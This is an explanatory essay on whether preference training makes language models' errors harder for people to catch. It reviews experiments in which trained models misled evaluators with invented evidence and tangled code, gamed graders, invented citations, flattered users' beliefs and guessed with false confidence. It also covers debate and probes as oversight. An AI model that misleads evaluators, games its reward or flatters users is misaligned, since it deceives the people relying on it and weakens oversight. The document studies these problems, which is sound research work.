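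Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that trial and error is much better suited to persuading people than to informing them. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep whichever works. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because success can't be measured quickly. Christiano's other examples include reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and making people feel less uncertain versus increasing what they know. He expected machine learning to widen the gap within each pair, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for achieving the measurable goal.

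He also expected people to cope for a while by noticing the problems and improving their measurements, much as OpenAI's researchers did with the white lines. He worried that the systems would eventually become too complicated for people to do this. That forecast about society as a whole goes well beyond what the robot hand example can support. The narrower point about persuasion applies directly to RLHF, where a person's approval is easy to measure but an improvement in their understanding is not.

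A model could also learn to pursue approval as a goal, working out what its grader wants and supplying it, rather than acquiring habits that happen to win approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the earlier example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin.

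To tell the two apart in language models, Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simple mathematical model, suggests that the more varied the training tasks are, the more likely a model is to reason about what earns reward rather than rely on a habit such as running to the right, because the reasoning works in every task and the habit in only some. A model that reasons this way could adapt to a check it had never encountered, which neither filtering nor a fixed habit would allow.

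### The software executive

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known version of the argument, using an analogy from business. An executive worried about errors in the company's software starts paying developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also find that it is easier to stop the software from reporting errors, so that it fails silently. The dashboard improves while customers have the same problems as before, and over time those problems get worse because nobody is tracking them.

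Wentworth thinks RLHF works in the same way. Engineers normally make a technology safe by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Training on human approval fixes some problems but makes the remaining ones harder to see, and so harder to fix. He therefore considers RLHF worse than other methods of making AI safe, which may fail but don't hide their failures. He adds that this can happen even if the model isn't clever, because people overlook some kinds of error systematically and training favours the errors they overlook.

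One critic replied that this treats a matter of degree as all or nothing. RLHF partly fixes problems and partly hides them. If trial and error can be more or less effective, and is good enough above some level, RLHF might be what gets developers there. It might also fall short, but the existence of hidden problems doesn't settle which.

Wentworth answered that companies would fix the visible problems anyway, because customers complain about them. Research on RLHF would make a difference only if ordinary commercial effort fell just short of what was needed, which he thought unlikely. His critic thought such cases were common enough to matter, including ones where RLHF works only because researchers have studied it in advance.

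Much of that dispute is about whether humanity will survive advanced AI, which the selection argument can't settle. The critic is right that the answer to a narrower question, whether RLHF does more to fix errors than to hide them, depends on the amounts. Suppose a detected error does one unit of harm, perhaps the time lost in asking again, and an undetected error does k units. In the first example, training removes 33.1 detected errors per 100 replies and adds 5.5 undetected ones, so it is worthwhile if k is below 6. When half the questions are too hard for the model, training only turns detected errors into undetected ones, so it does harm if k is above 1.

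The analogy also makes the hiding look more deliberate than it need be, because the developers know they are silencing error messages, and filtering can hide errors without anyone knowing. And a human evaluator reads the reply itself, not just a count of error messages, and will often notice that something is wrong. A better comparison might be an executive who tries out the software every day and pays for whatever seems to work. The developers would then fix many more bugs, and the remaining ones would be those the executive never runs into.

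### Does the argument prove too much?

If selecting for approval favours hidden flaws, so does nearly every other way of choosing things. A hospital that compares pneumonia classifiers by their scores on its own X-rays would favour one that recognises which hospital an X-ray came from, as long as the test doesn't reveal this. A company that buys software after a demonstration favours software whose flaws the demonstration leaves out. Managers promote people whose mistakes they haven't noticed. Wentworth accepts this, and says that organisations constantly give their members reasons to hide problems.

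RLHF might differ from earlier methods in how strongly it selects for flaws that pass the test, but not in the fact that it favours them. Picking the best of ten candidates can make any particular kind of candidate at most ten times as likely to be chosen, because it has ten chances to appear. In the formula for RLHF with β at 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies a reply's weight by e^10, or about 22,000. Suppose that one reply in 10,000 has a flaw that leads evaluators to rate it a full point above every other reply. Picking the best of ten would raise the flaw's frequency to at most one in 1,000, while RLHF training could raise it to about 69%.

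Real effects should be much smaller, because few flaws are that appealing and the calculation assumes perfect optimisation. Automatic tests can also strongly favour errors that pass inspection, since a program can grade millions of outputs and also misses some kinds of error.

A classifier can't get a better score by presenting its answer more convincingly, whereas in RLHF the evaluator's opinion of the reply is the score. Better evidence can improve that opinion, but so can a confident tone or an invented statistic, and training will strengthen whichever is easiest for the model to produce.

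## Experiments on whether people miss more errors after preference training

The most direct test of the selection argument is to show people a model's answers from before and after preference training, without telling them which are which, and count how many wrong answers they accept. Wen and colleagues ran this test in 2024, using about 150 hours of human evaluation. People accepted wrong answers much more often after the training, although other researchers later found problems in the training setup that probably exaggerated the effect.

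### One model before and after training

Wen and colleagues used two small language models with about seven billion weights each. One, based on Meta's Llama 2, answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. It had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The other, based on DeepSeek-Coder, wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS collection.

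The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, with a different reward model each time. One had learned from people's ratings of arguments for answers to reading questions. The other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots and choose the better one. They trained the programming model only against the two easiest tests for each problem, without human ratings.

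In the evaluation, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had dropped people who did badly or carelessly in practice rounds, and they paid more for correct verdicts, so these evaluators were probably more careful than an ordinary user.

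Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, but approval rose in all of them.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

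A wrong verdict can mean accepting a wrong output or rejecting a correct one. The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it can't have risen because the model learned to answer the questions where its errors used to be obvious. Correctness barely changed, so the number of undetected errors per 100 outputs must have risen too.

The evaluators didn't put less effort into checking the trained model's work either. They used the full three minutes on both versions' answers, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Most of the sample contained equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs, and the evaluators didn't know which version of the model had written each one.

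Changes in approval and wrong verdicts suggest that the evaluators mainly became worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, rather than readier to accept everything, as better writing by the trained model might have made them. Accepting more wrong outputs raises both figures, while accepting more correct outputs raises approval but lowers the number of wrong verdicts. For the programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and wrong verdicts by 14.4, so almost all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the reward model based on ratings of arguments, approval rose by 6.0 points and wrong verdicts by 15.6. If correctness stayed the same, people must have accepted more wrong answers and fewer correct ones. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, and about half the answers correct, acceptance rose by roughly 17 points for wrong answers and 2 points for correct ones.

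The share of wrong verdicts also rose for most evaluators. It rose for 71% with the reward model based on ratings of arguments (p = 0.003), 76% with the Chatbot Arena one (p = 0.003) and 90% in the programming task (p = 0.049). The programming p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and with ten programmers, a slightly different result from one of them could easily have raised it above the threshold.

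### How the wrong answers changed

The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after training. Evaluators noticed when the untrained model's made-up evidence was nonsensical or unrelated to the answer, as it sometimes was, but after training the made-up evidence tended to support the answer. The trained model also got better at picking real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong choice, and these can mislead even someone who checks the quotation.

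One question was about the Belphins, robots that rule Earth in a science fiction story. Both versions of the model wrongly said they were aliens. An evaluator rejected the untrained model's argument because the lines it quoted didn't show that the Belphins weren't robots. The trained model quoted other lines, and the evaluator wrote that it had provided the evidence needed.

The untrained model's arguments also often contradicted themselves. Some began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, which revealed the error. The trained model's arguments defended one answer throughout, and their fallacies were subtler.

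The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled logic. Evaluators struggled to find the errors by reading the code, so they relied on writing tests. They usually wrote only a few simple ones, and the wrong programs often passed them all. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program was better, passing 58.3% of the official tests, but its error was easier to catch because it failed the evaluator's first test.

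Evaluators also often started by looking for code that might crash on unusual inputs, such as by reading past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer such mistakes. Wen and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the change, so the examples don't show how common each pattern was. They did measure the drop in helper functions and the rise in complexity across the incorrect programs.

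These results are close to what the selection argument predicts. The model never saw the students' tests during training, but it had learned to pass easy tests like the ones they wrote.

### Training the same models to be correct

Wen and colleagues called the effect "U-Sophistry", for unintended sophistry, because they hadn't meant to train models to mislead people. To test whether the imperfect rewards were responsible, they trained the same starting models with perfect rewards. The question-answering model earned a reward only for choosing the correct answer, and the programming model only for passing all the tests. Evaluators then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions.

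With the perfect reward, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the larger increase, because if reinforcement learning in general made the models' output smoother and so harder to fault, the perfect reward should have had much the same effect.

The comparison for the question-answering model is harder to interpret than it looks. The perfect reward did not depend on the argument, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure", which the researchers counted as not accepting the answer. The model may have misled fewer people only because it had not been trained to argue well. A fairer control would have rewarded good arguments, but only for correct answers.

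The programming control doesn't have this problem, because both rewards came from running tests and differed only in the number of tests. But this also weakens the link to human approval. Two easy automatic tests were enough to produce the effect, so a developer who used a few easy tests to save time might get the same result without RLHF.

### The missing pages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) posed the main challenge to the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the original code, but became suspicious when their trained models answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, A or B.

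The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model in training. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story.

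Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the Chatbot Arena reward model, in which the reward rose during training but accuracy did not. They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result seems to depend on both the missing text and other details of the setup.

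Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, because people in a hurry can't check long articles either. That is a reasonable defence of limiting what the reward model saw, although Chandna's team points out that the original paper never mentions it. It is a weaker defence of limiting what the answering model saw, because a chatbot that answers questions about a long document normally has the text, though real raters may skip most of it.

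Because the stories were shortened, the experiment resembles the earlier worked example in which the questions were too hard for the model and accuracy couldn't rise. Accuracy may still have had some room to improve, since it rose when the researchers rewarded correctness directly, assuming they used the same shortened stories. But the jump from 46.7% to 70.2% is probably a better guide to questions a model can't answer than to questions it can.

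The replication also has a large gap, because no people took part. It shows that RLHF can make this kind of model much more accurate when the model has the information it needs, but not whether readers would catch more or fewer of the 28% of answers that were still wrong. Training can raise both accuracy and the false positive rate, as in the earlier worked examples. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model would have to exploit the reward model before it could mislead people. That doesn't quite follow, since a reward model that perfectly imitated a fallible evaluator would still reward the errors the evaluator misses.

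The critics didn't retrain the programming model, but they found that its training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The missing information was a much smaller problem here than in the reading task, so the critique weakens the programming result less. However, the programming result comes from only ten evaluators and has a p-value of 0.049.

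### When a model may decline to answer

In the reading task, the model had to pick one of two answers. Chatbots can also decline to answer, so training can change which errors reach the reader by changing how often the model answers. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied this in 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project.

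The researchers gave the models five types of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and transforming information, for instance by extracting the domain from an email address. They worded every question in 15 ways and used automatic rules to sort about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant response might be a refusal, an admission of ignorance or text that didn't answer the question.

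They summarised what models do when they fail to give a correct answer with the ratio

incorrect / (avoidant + incorrect).

Suppose an untuned model gets 30 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong. Its ratio of wrong answers to all questions it didn't get right is 20/70, or 29%. A tuned version gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong, so its ratio is 35/40, or 88%. The tuned model is right twice as often, but someone who relies on it also gets 15 more wrong answers. The ratio doesn't measure how often a model fails. A model that got 95 questions right and 5 wrong would score 100%, the worst possible ratio, despite being far more useful than either of the others.

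Tuned models gave more correct answers than untuned ones, but they also gave more incorrect answers and avoided questions much less often. GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question. Models also did not reliably avoid more questions as difficulty increased, so they made more errors on harder questions, usually without warning.

Zhou and colleagues then asked people to classify responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. People frequently accepted wrong answers, including on questions they could tell were hard. The only exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where almost anyone can check the answer. The published results break these mistakes down by difficulty, but don't show whether people missed a larger share of the tuned models' errors than of the untuned models'. The study is therefore good evidence that tuned models gave more wrong answers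 in place of obvious non-answers, but weaker evidence that the wrong answers became more convincing.

### Scale, instructions or human feedback

Several things changed at once, so these findings can't be attributed to RLHF alone. Among the untuned models, incorrect answers became considerably more common as models got larger, and made up a larger share of all failures. Some of the shift therefore occurs without tuning.

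Much of the avoidance in untuned models also wasn't due to caution. A base model may respond to an arithmetic problem with another arithmetic problem, which a reader can easily see is not an answer. Any training that teaches a model to answer questions will remove most of these failures, but when the model doesn't know the answer, it is likely to give a wrong one instead.

The BLOOM family is the best evidence for this explanation. Six of its twelve models, called BLOOMz, are instruction-tuned versions of the other six, which means they were trained further on examples of many different tasks. None of the twelve had RLHF, yet Zhou and colleagues report the same general pattern for this family as for the others, so instruction tuning can evidently produce it without RLHF.

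The results for OpenAI's models are harder to interpret. Avoidance fell drastically between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF, but text-davinci-003 was also far larger. Two models in between, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, had learned by imitating human demonstrations and the best of other models' outputs. Even this method selects for approval to some extent, because somebody or something had to decide which outputs were best.

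The three LLaMA-2 chat models had RLHF, and each has an untuned partner of the same size. But the chat models were also trained to follow instructions, so comparing the pairs doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from the effect of instruction training. The shift from avoiding questions to answering them wrongly was smaller in this family than in the GPT models. Wen and colleagues' comparison before and after RLHF is a better guide to what RLHF adds.

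RLHF may still have contributed. Zhou and colleagues note that developers have usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain, and quote one team's aim of a model that is "never evasive". When tuned models did still avoid answering, they more often admitted ignorance and less often produced irrelevant text, which was an improvement.

Independent experts pointed out other limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Most participants were not specialists, and few people use chatbots for anagrams or very long sums. The models also dated from 2023 or earlier. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist, tried the paper's example questions on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, and it did significantly better on the ones GPT-4 had failed. The models in both studies are now several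 generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots.

### Newer models and planted errors

No published study appears to have repeated the before-and-after comparison with human evaluators on a leading 2026 model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) came closest in one respect, by comparing open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters at different stages of training. The models answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine, and the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in models with further training.

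An evaluator could easily miss a made-up reference, because it looks like a real one until somebody looks it up. Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the cited works existed. It picked the further-trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. An evaluator who counted references without checking them would presumably do the same.

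But the results don't show that human preferences caused the models to invent sources. The further training included imitation and instruction tuning as well as preference training, and a model trained to follow instructions may invent a source simply because someone asks for one. Explicitly asking for citations did sharply increase the number of invented sources in the further-trained models. Naboulsi had also predicted that further training would raise the rate most in the situations that most encouraged invention, but it didn't. The automatic judge sometimes failed to confirm real works, so some of the rates are probably too high.

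Most recent studies with human participants plant the errors instead. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people did three tasks with a chatbot that researchers had supplied with plausible misinformation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed five questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for particular positions, some of them incorrect. These designs are useful for studying how people respond to wrong answers, but because the researchers choose the errors, the results can't show where errors would occur as a result of training.

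Planted errors provide a useful baseline. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether education experts could spot mistakes in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and missed the other 56%, which is the false positive rate. They also objected to 10% of the correct assessments. The false positive rate is between those for the trained model's programs and answers in the 2024 experiment, although no training had adapted these errors to the experts.

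The experts' sensitivity, d′, was about 1.1, and their response bias, c, was about 0.7, so they missed errors partly because they were reluctant to object. With the same sensitivity and no such reluctance, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but also objected to 29% of the correct assessments. Experts who noticed a problem didn't always change their own ratings. They revised them in 21% of cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% in cases where the system was right.

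### Whether help makes errors easier to catch

Better evaluators would weaken the selection effect, since training can only favour the errors they miss. One inexpensive idea is to show people the case for both answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4, and told them that it was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions. Half of them read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it.

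This made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. If a model is right three times as often as it is wrong, a nine-point gain on the questions it gets wrong is cancelled out by a three-point loss on the rest. That would happen if the two-sided arguments made people more willing to disagree with the model but not much better at knowing when to do so.

In a second study, participants could research GPT-4's long answers online, and some also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, including the wrong ones. People may search for support for what they have just read, or not know enough to recognise a contradiction. The guidance brought no overall benefit.

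Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment, in which people working with a language model did better than people or the model did alone. Part of the success probably came from people who already knew answers that the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right.

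Another approach is to have an AI system look for the flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts earlier experiments in which AI critics helped people find problems in summaries and code, though the critics also made up problems. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own outputs were harder to criticise. Across four games designed to test oversight, the overseer succeeded less often as the system being overseen got stronger.

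Detectors that use a model's internal activity have also had trouble with unintended errors. Wen and colleagues tested one such detector, a small classifier called a probe. It was nearly perfect at identifying flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them in response to a trigger. But it did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' own RLHF-trained programming model.

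There is better evidence for debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Its experiments had 507 participants in total. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

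Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other judges questioned a single AI consultant, which argued for the right answer in half the sessions and the wrong one in the rest. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, about what they would have got by always agreeing with the consultant. The researchers treat the consultant setup as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF, where the evaluator also hears only one side.

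The gain probably overstates the benefit of debate somewhat, because the judges in the debate condition started below 50% and had more room to improve. The final scores are only about nine points apart, and the judges still got more than 40% of the questions wrong after a debate. Accuracy rose to 65.3% when the researchers weighted and combined several people's votes.

Earlier results on debate were also mixed. Carro and colleagues report that short debates didn't help people answer questions from QuALITY, the reading test in Wen's experiment, when the judges couldn't see the full text. But debate beat a single consultant when the debaters had a source text that the judge couldn't see. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges of debates about COVID-19 claims were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for language models playing people with particular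 backgrounds and beliefs.

Leaving the judging to AI would be much cheaper during training, but debate did not reliably help AI judges in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. In one setup, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, although the fall could have been due to chance.

Catching errors in a finished answer is also easier than training a model against the same check, because during training the model can learn what gets past the check. Carro and colleagues cite one experiment in which debate training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another, models trained through debate exploited the reward less than models given standard training on AI feedback.

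## Overconfidence, agreement with the user and persuasion

People can accept a wrong answer because it sounds more certain than it should, agrees with what they already believe, or is well argued. Evaluators tend to like all three qualities, so training models for their approval could strengthen them. The evidence that it does is mixed, and the newest chatbots differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know something.

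### Calibration before and after RLHF

A well-calibrated system is right about as often as its confidence implies. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers group a model's answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers and gets 45 of those right (75%), a gap of 15 points. It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 right (60%), so there is no gap. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A low error alone doesn't make a model useful. If it had instead given all 100 answers a confidence of 69%, its error would be zero, but its confidence would be no help in finding the 31 wrong ones.

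The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On multiple-choice questions with four options, GPT-4's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.7 percentage points before RLHF and 7.4 afterwards. Accuracy hardly changed on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, where the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

Much of this damage may be easy to undo. Training may simply have stretched the scores that softmax turns into probabilities, which makes the probabilities more extreme without changing which answer is most likely. Dividing the scores by a constant, called the temperature, reverses the stretch. If a model gives one of two answers a probability of 95%, a temperature of 2.5 lowers it to 76%. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that RLHF-trained models looked very miscalibrated,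 but that applying this same temperature largely fixed the problem on several tests.

Newer models show much the same pattern. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) studied four small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, average overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy stayed almost the same. After Moon fitted a temperature to each version, little difference in calibration remained.

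Other parts of training can harm calibration as much as RLHF does. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning significantly damaged calibration and that adding RLHF made little difference. The review *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the conversational format, because instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own output than in the same answer from a user. RLHF may also make models more sensitive to how a question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that when researchers reworded a question, the answers of Llama 2's RLHF-trained chat version varied more than those of Llama 2 itself.

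Successive models from one company can differ far more in calibration than GPT-4 did before and after RLHF. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right on 93% of the medical exam questions where it gave its answer a probability of about 96%, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 at similar confidence.

### Confident wording

Chatbot users rarely see these probabilities. They see the wording of the reply, which affects their approval more directly. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested how people judged generated replies that varied in assertiveness. People preferred the more assertive replies, and the tone also affected how they marked errors. Their overall preferences reflected many kinds of flaw but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The paper has only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

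*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that RLHF tended to make models overstate their confidence, and traced this to reward models that gave higher scores to confident replies regardless of the replies' quality. A model trained on such scores can earn more reward by changing "60% sure" to "95% sure" without improving its answers.

The paper also tested two remedies. One adds explicit confidence scores to the reward model's training data, so that it learns to favour high confidence only in good replies. The other adjusts the reward during reinforcement learning, so that higher stated confidence raises the reward for a reply that scores above the recent average and lowers it for one that scores below. Both reduced calibration error while keeping performance about the same. But the second remedy ties confidence to the reward model's score rather than to whether the reply is correct, so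 a polished but wrong reply with a high score would still get extra reward for stating high confidence.

### When guessing pays

Overconfidence can also arise without people approving of it. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero.

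A random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 attempts, so a model that guessed 1,000 unknown birthdays would gain about three points and give about 997 wrong answers. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

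Now suppose that a wrong answer costs k points. The expected score from answering is

p − k(1 − p),

which is above zero only if p > k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only when p is above some threshold t, set k/(1 + k) equal to t and solve for k:

k = t/(1 − t).

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a confidence threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose including the threshold in the instructions of mainstream tests, because no single way of answering is best for every penalty.

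This explanation competes with the one based on approval, since an automatic grader with an answer key creates the same incentive. But human evaluators can make the incentive stronger. Suppose an evaluator approves every correct answer and 70% of wrong ones. A model with a 10% chance of being right then has a 73% chance of approval if it answers (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7). Declining would be the better choice only if the evaluator valued "I don't know" at more than 0.73 of an approved answer. If the evaluator always recognised wrong answers, that threshold would fall to 0.1.

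A penalty also works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which trains models with an equivalent scoring rule, notes that the rule gives a model a reason to abstain but doesn't ensure that it knows its probability of success. Stating the rule in the prompt has had limited success so far. Kalai and colleagues tried this with four leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of their argument published in *Nature*. According to Moon, the models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they all scored worse than if they had answered nothing.

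Moon's small open models did no better at a threshold of 75%. Moon then added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", which raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. But with that line added, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. How often the models answered depended much more on the wording of the prompt than on the penalty for a mistake.

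### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, does penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).

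This is almost the same ratio that Zhou and colleagues used, so it covers only the questions that a model doesn't get right.

The rates at which models guessed in late 2026 ranged from 4% to 59%. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

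The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the published figures are enough to estimate how often some of these models are wrong.

| Model | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.5 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 50% |
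| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it knows more. Whether it is better than Argon depends on how much a mistake matters. If each wrong answer loses k points, Fable scores 79 − 12k and Argon 48 − 2k, so Fable is ahead as long as k is below 3.1. At that penalty, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above about 76%. Someone who can quickly check the answers would probably prefer Fable, and someone who acts on them unchecked might prefer Argon.

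Companies have also changed these rates quickly. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* gives Gemini 3 Pro a rate of 88%, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that its successor's rate was 38 points lower. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon a rate of 15% on the same, older version of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. The rate also depends on a model's settings. Carbon's is 11% at high reasoning effort but 4% at medium effort.

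Guessing rates vary so much that preference training probably doesn't make guessing inevitable. Google DeepMind lists human-preference data in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemini 4's training probably includes some too. If so, a model can have preference training and still almost never guess on questions like these.

Preference training may still push models towards guessing while other training pushes them away from it, and the companies don't publish enough about their methods to separate the two effects. It is also easiest to teach a model to decline short factual questions, because a program can check the answers. A model that declines to guess a date may still put a doubtful claim in the middle of a long report, where nobody offers it the option of saying "I don't know".

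### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear or already believe, at the expense of accuracy. Users have trouble catching the resulting errors because people are less likely to question claims they already believe. Two users with opposite mistaken beliefs could ask the same question and get opposite wrong answers, and each would miss an error that the other would notice.

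*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised an argument more when the user said they liked it. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell, by up to 27% for Llama 2. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the chatbots often apologised and changed it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

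The researchers then looked for a cause in the feedback. They had a language model label features of the replies in about 15,000 pairs that people had compared for an earlier Anthropic project, then used those features to predict which reply people preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, although people also tended to prefer truthful replies. In another test, both people and a reward model sometimes chose a well-written reply that agreed with a user's misconception over one that corrected it, and they did so more often with harder misconceptions.

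These results fit the later finding by Shapira and colleagues that reward models favoured agreement with a user's mistake on 30% to 40% of prompts. But Sharma and colleagues also found that optimising against a reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. The model was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, so its earlier training must have contributed. People often agree with each other in writing, and a base model learns to do the same when it continues a conversation.

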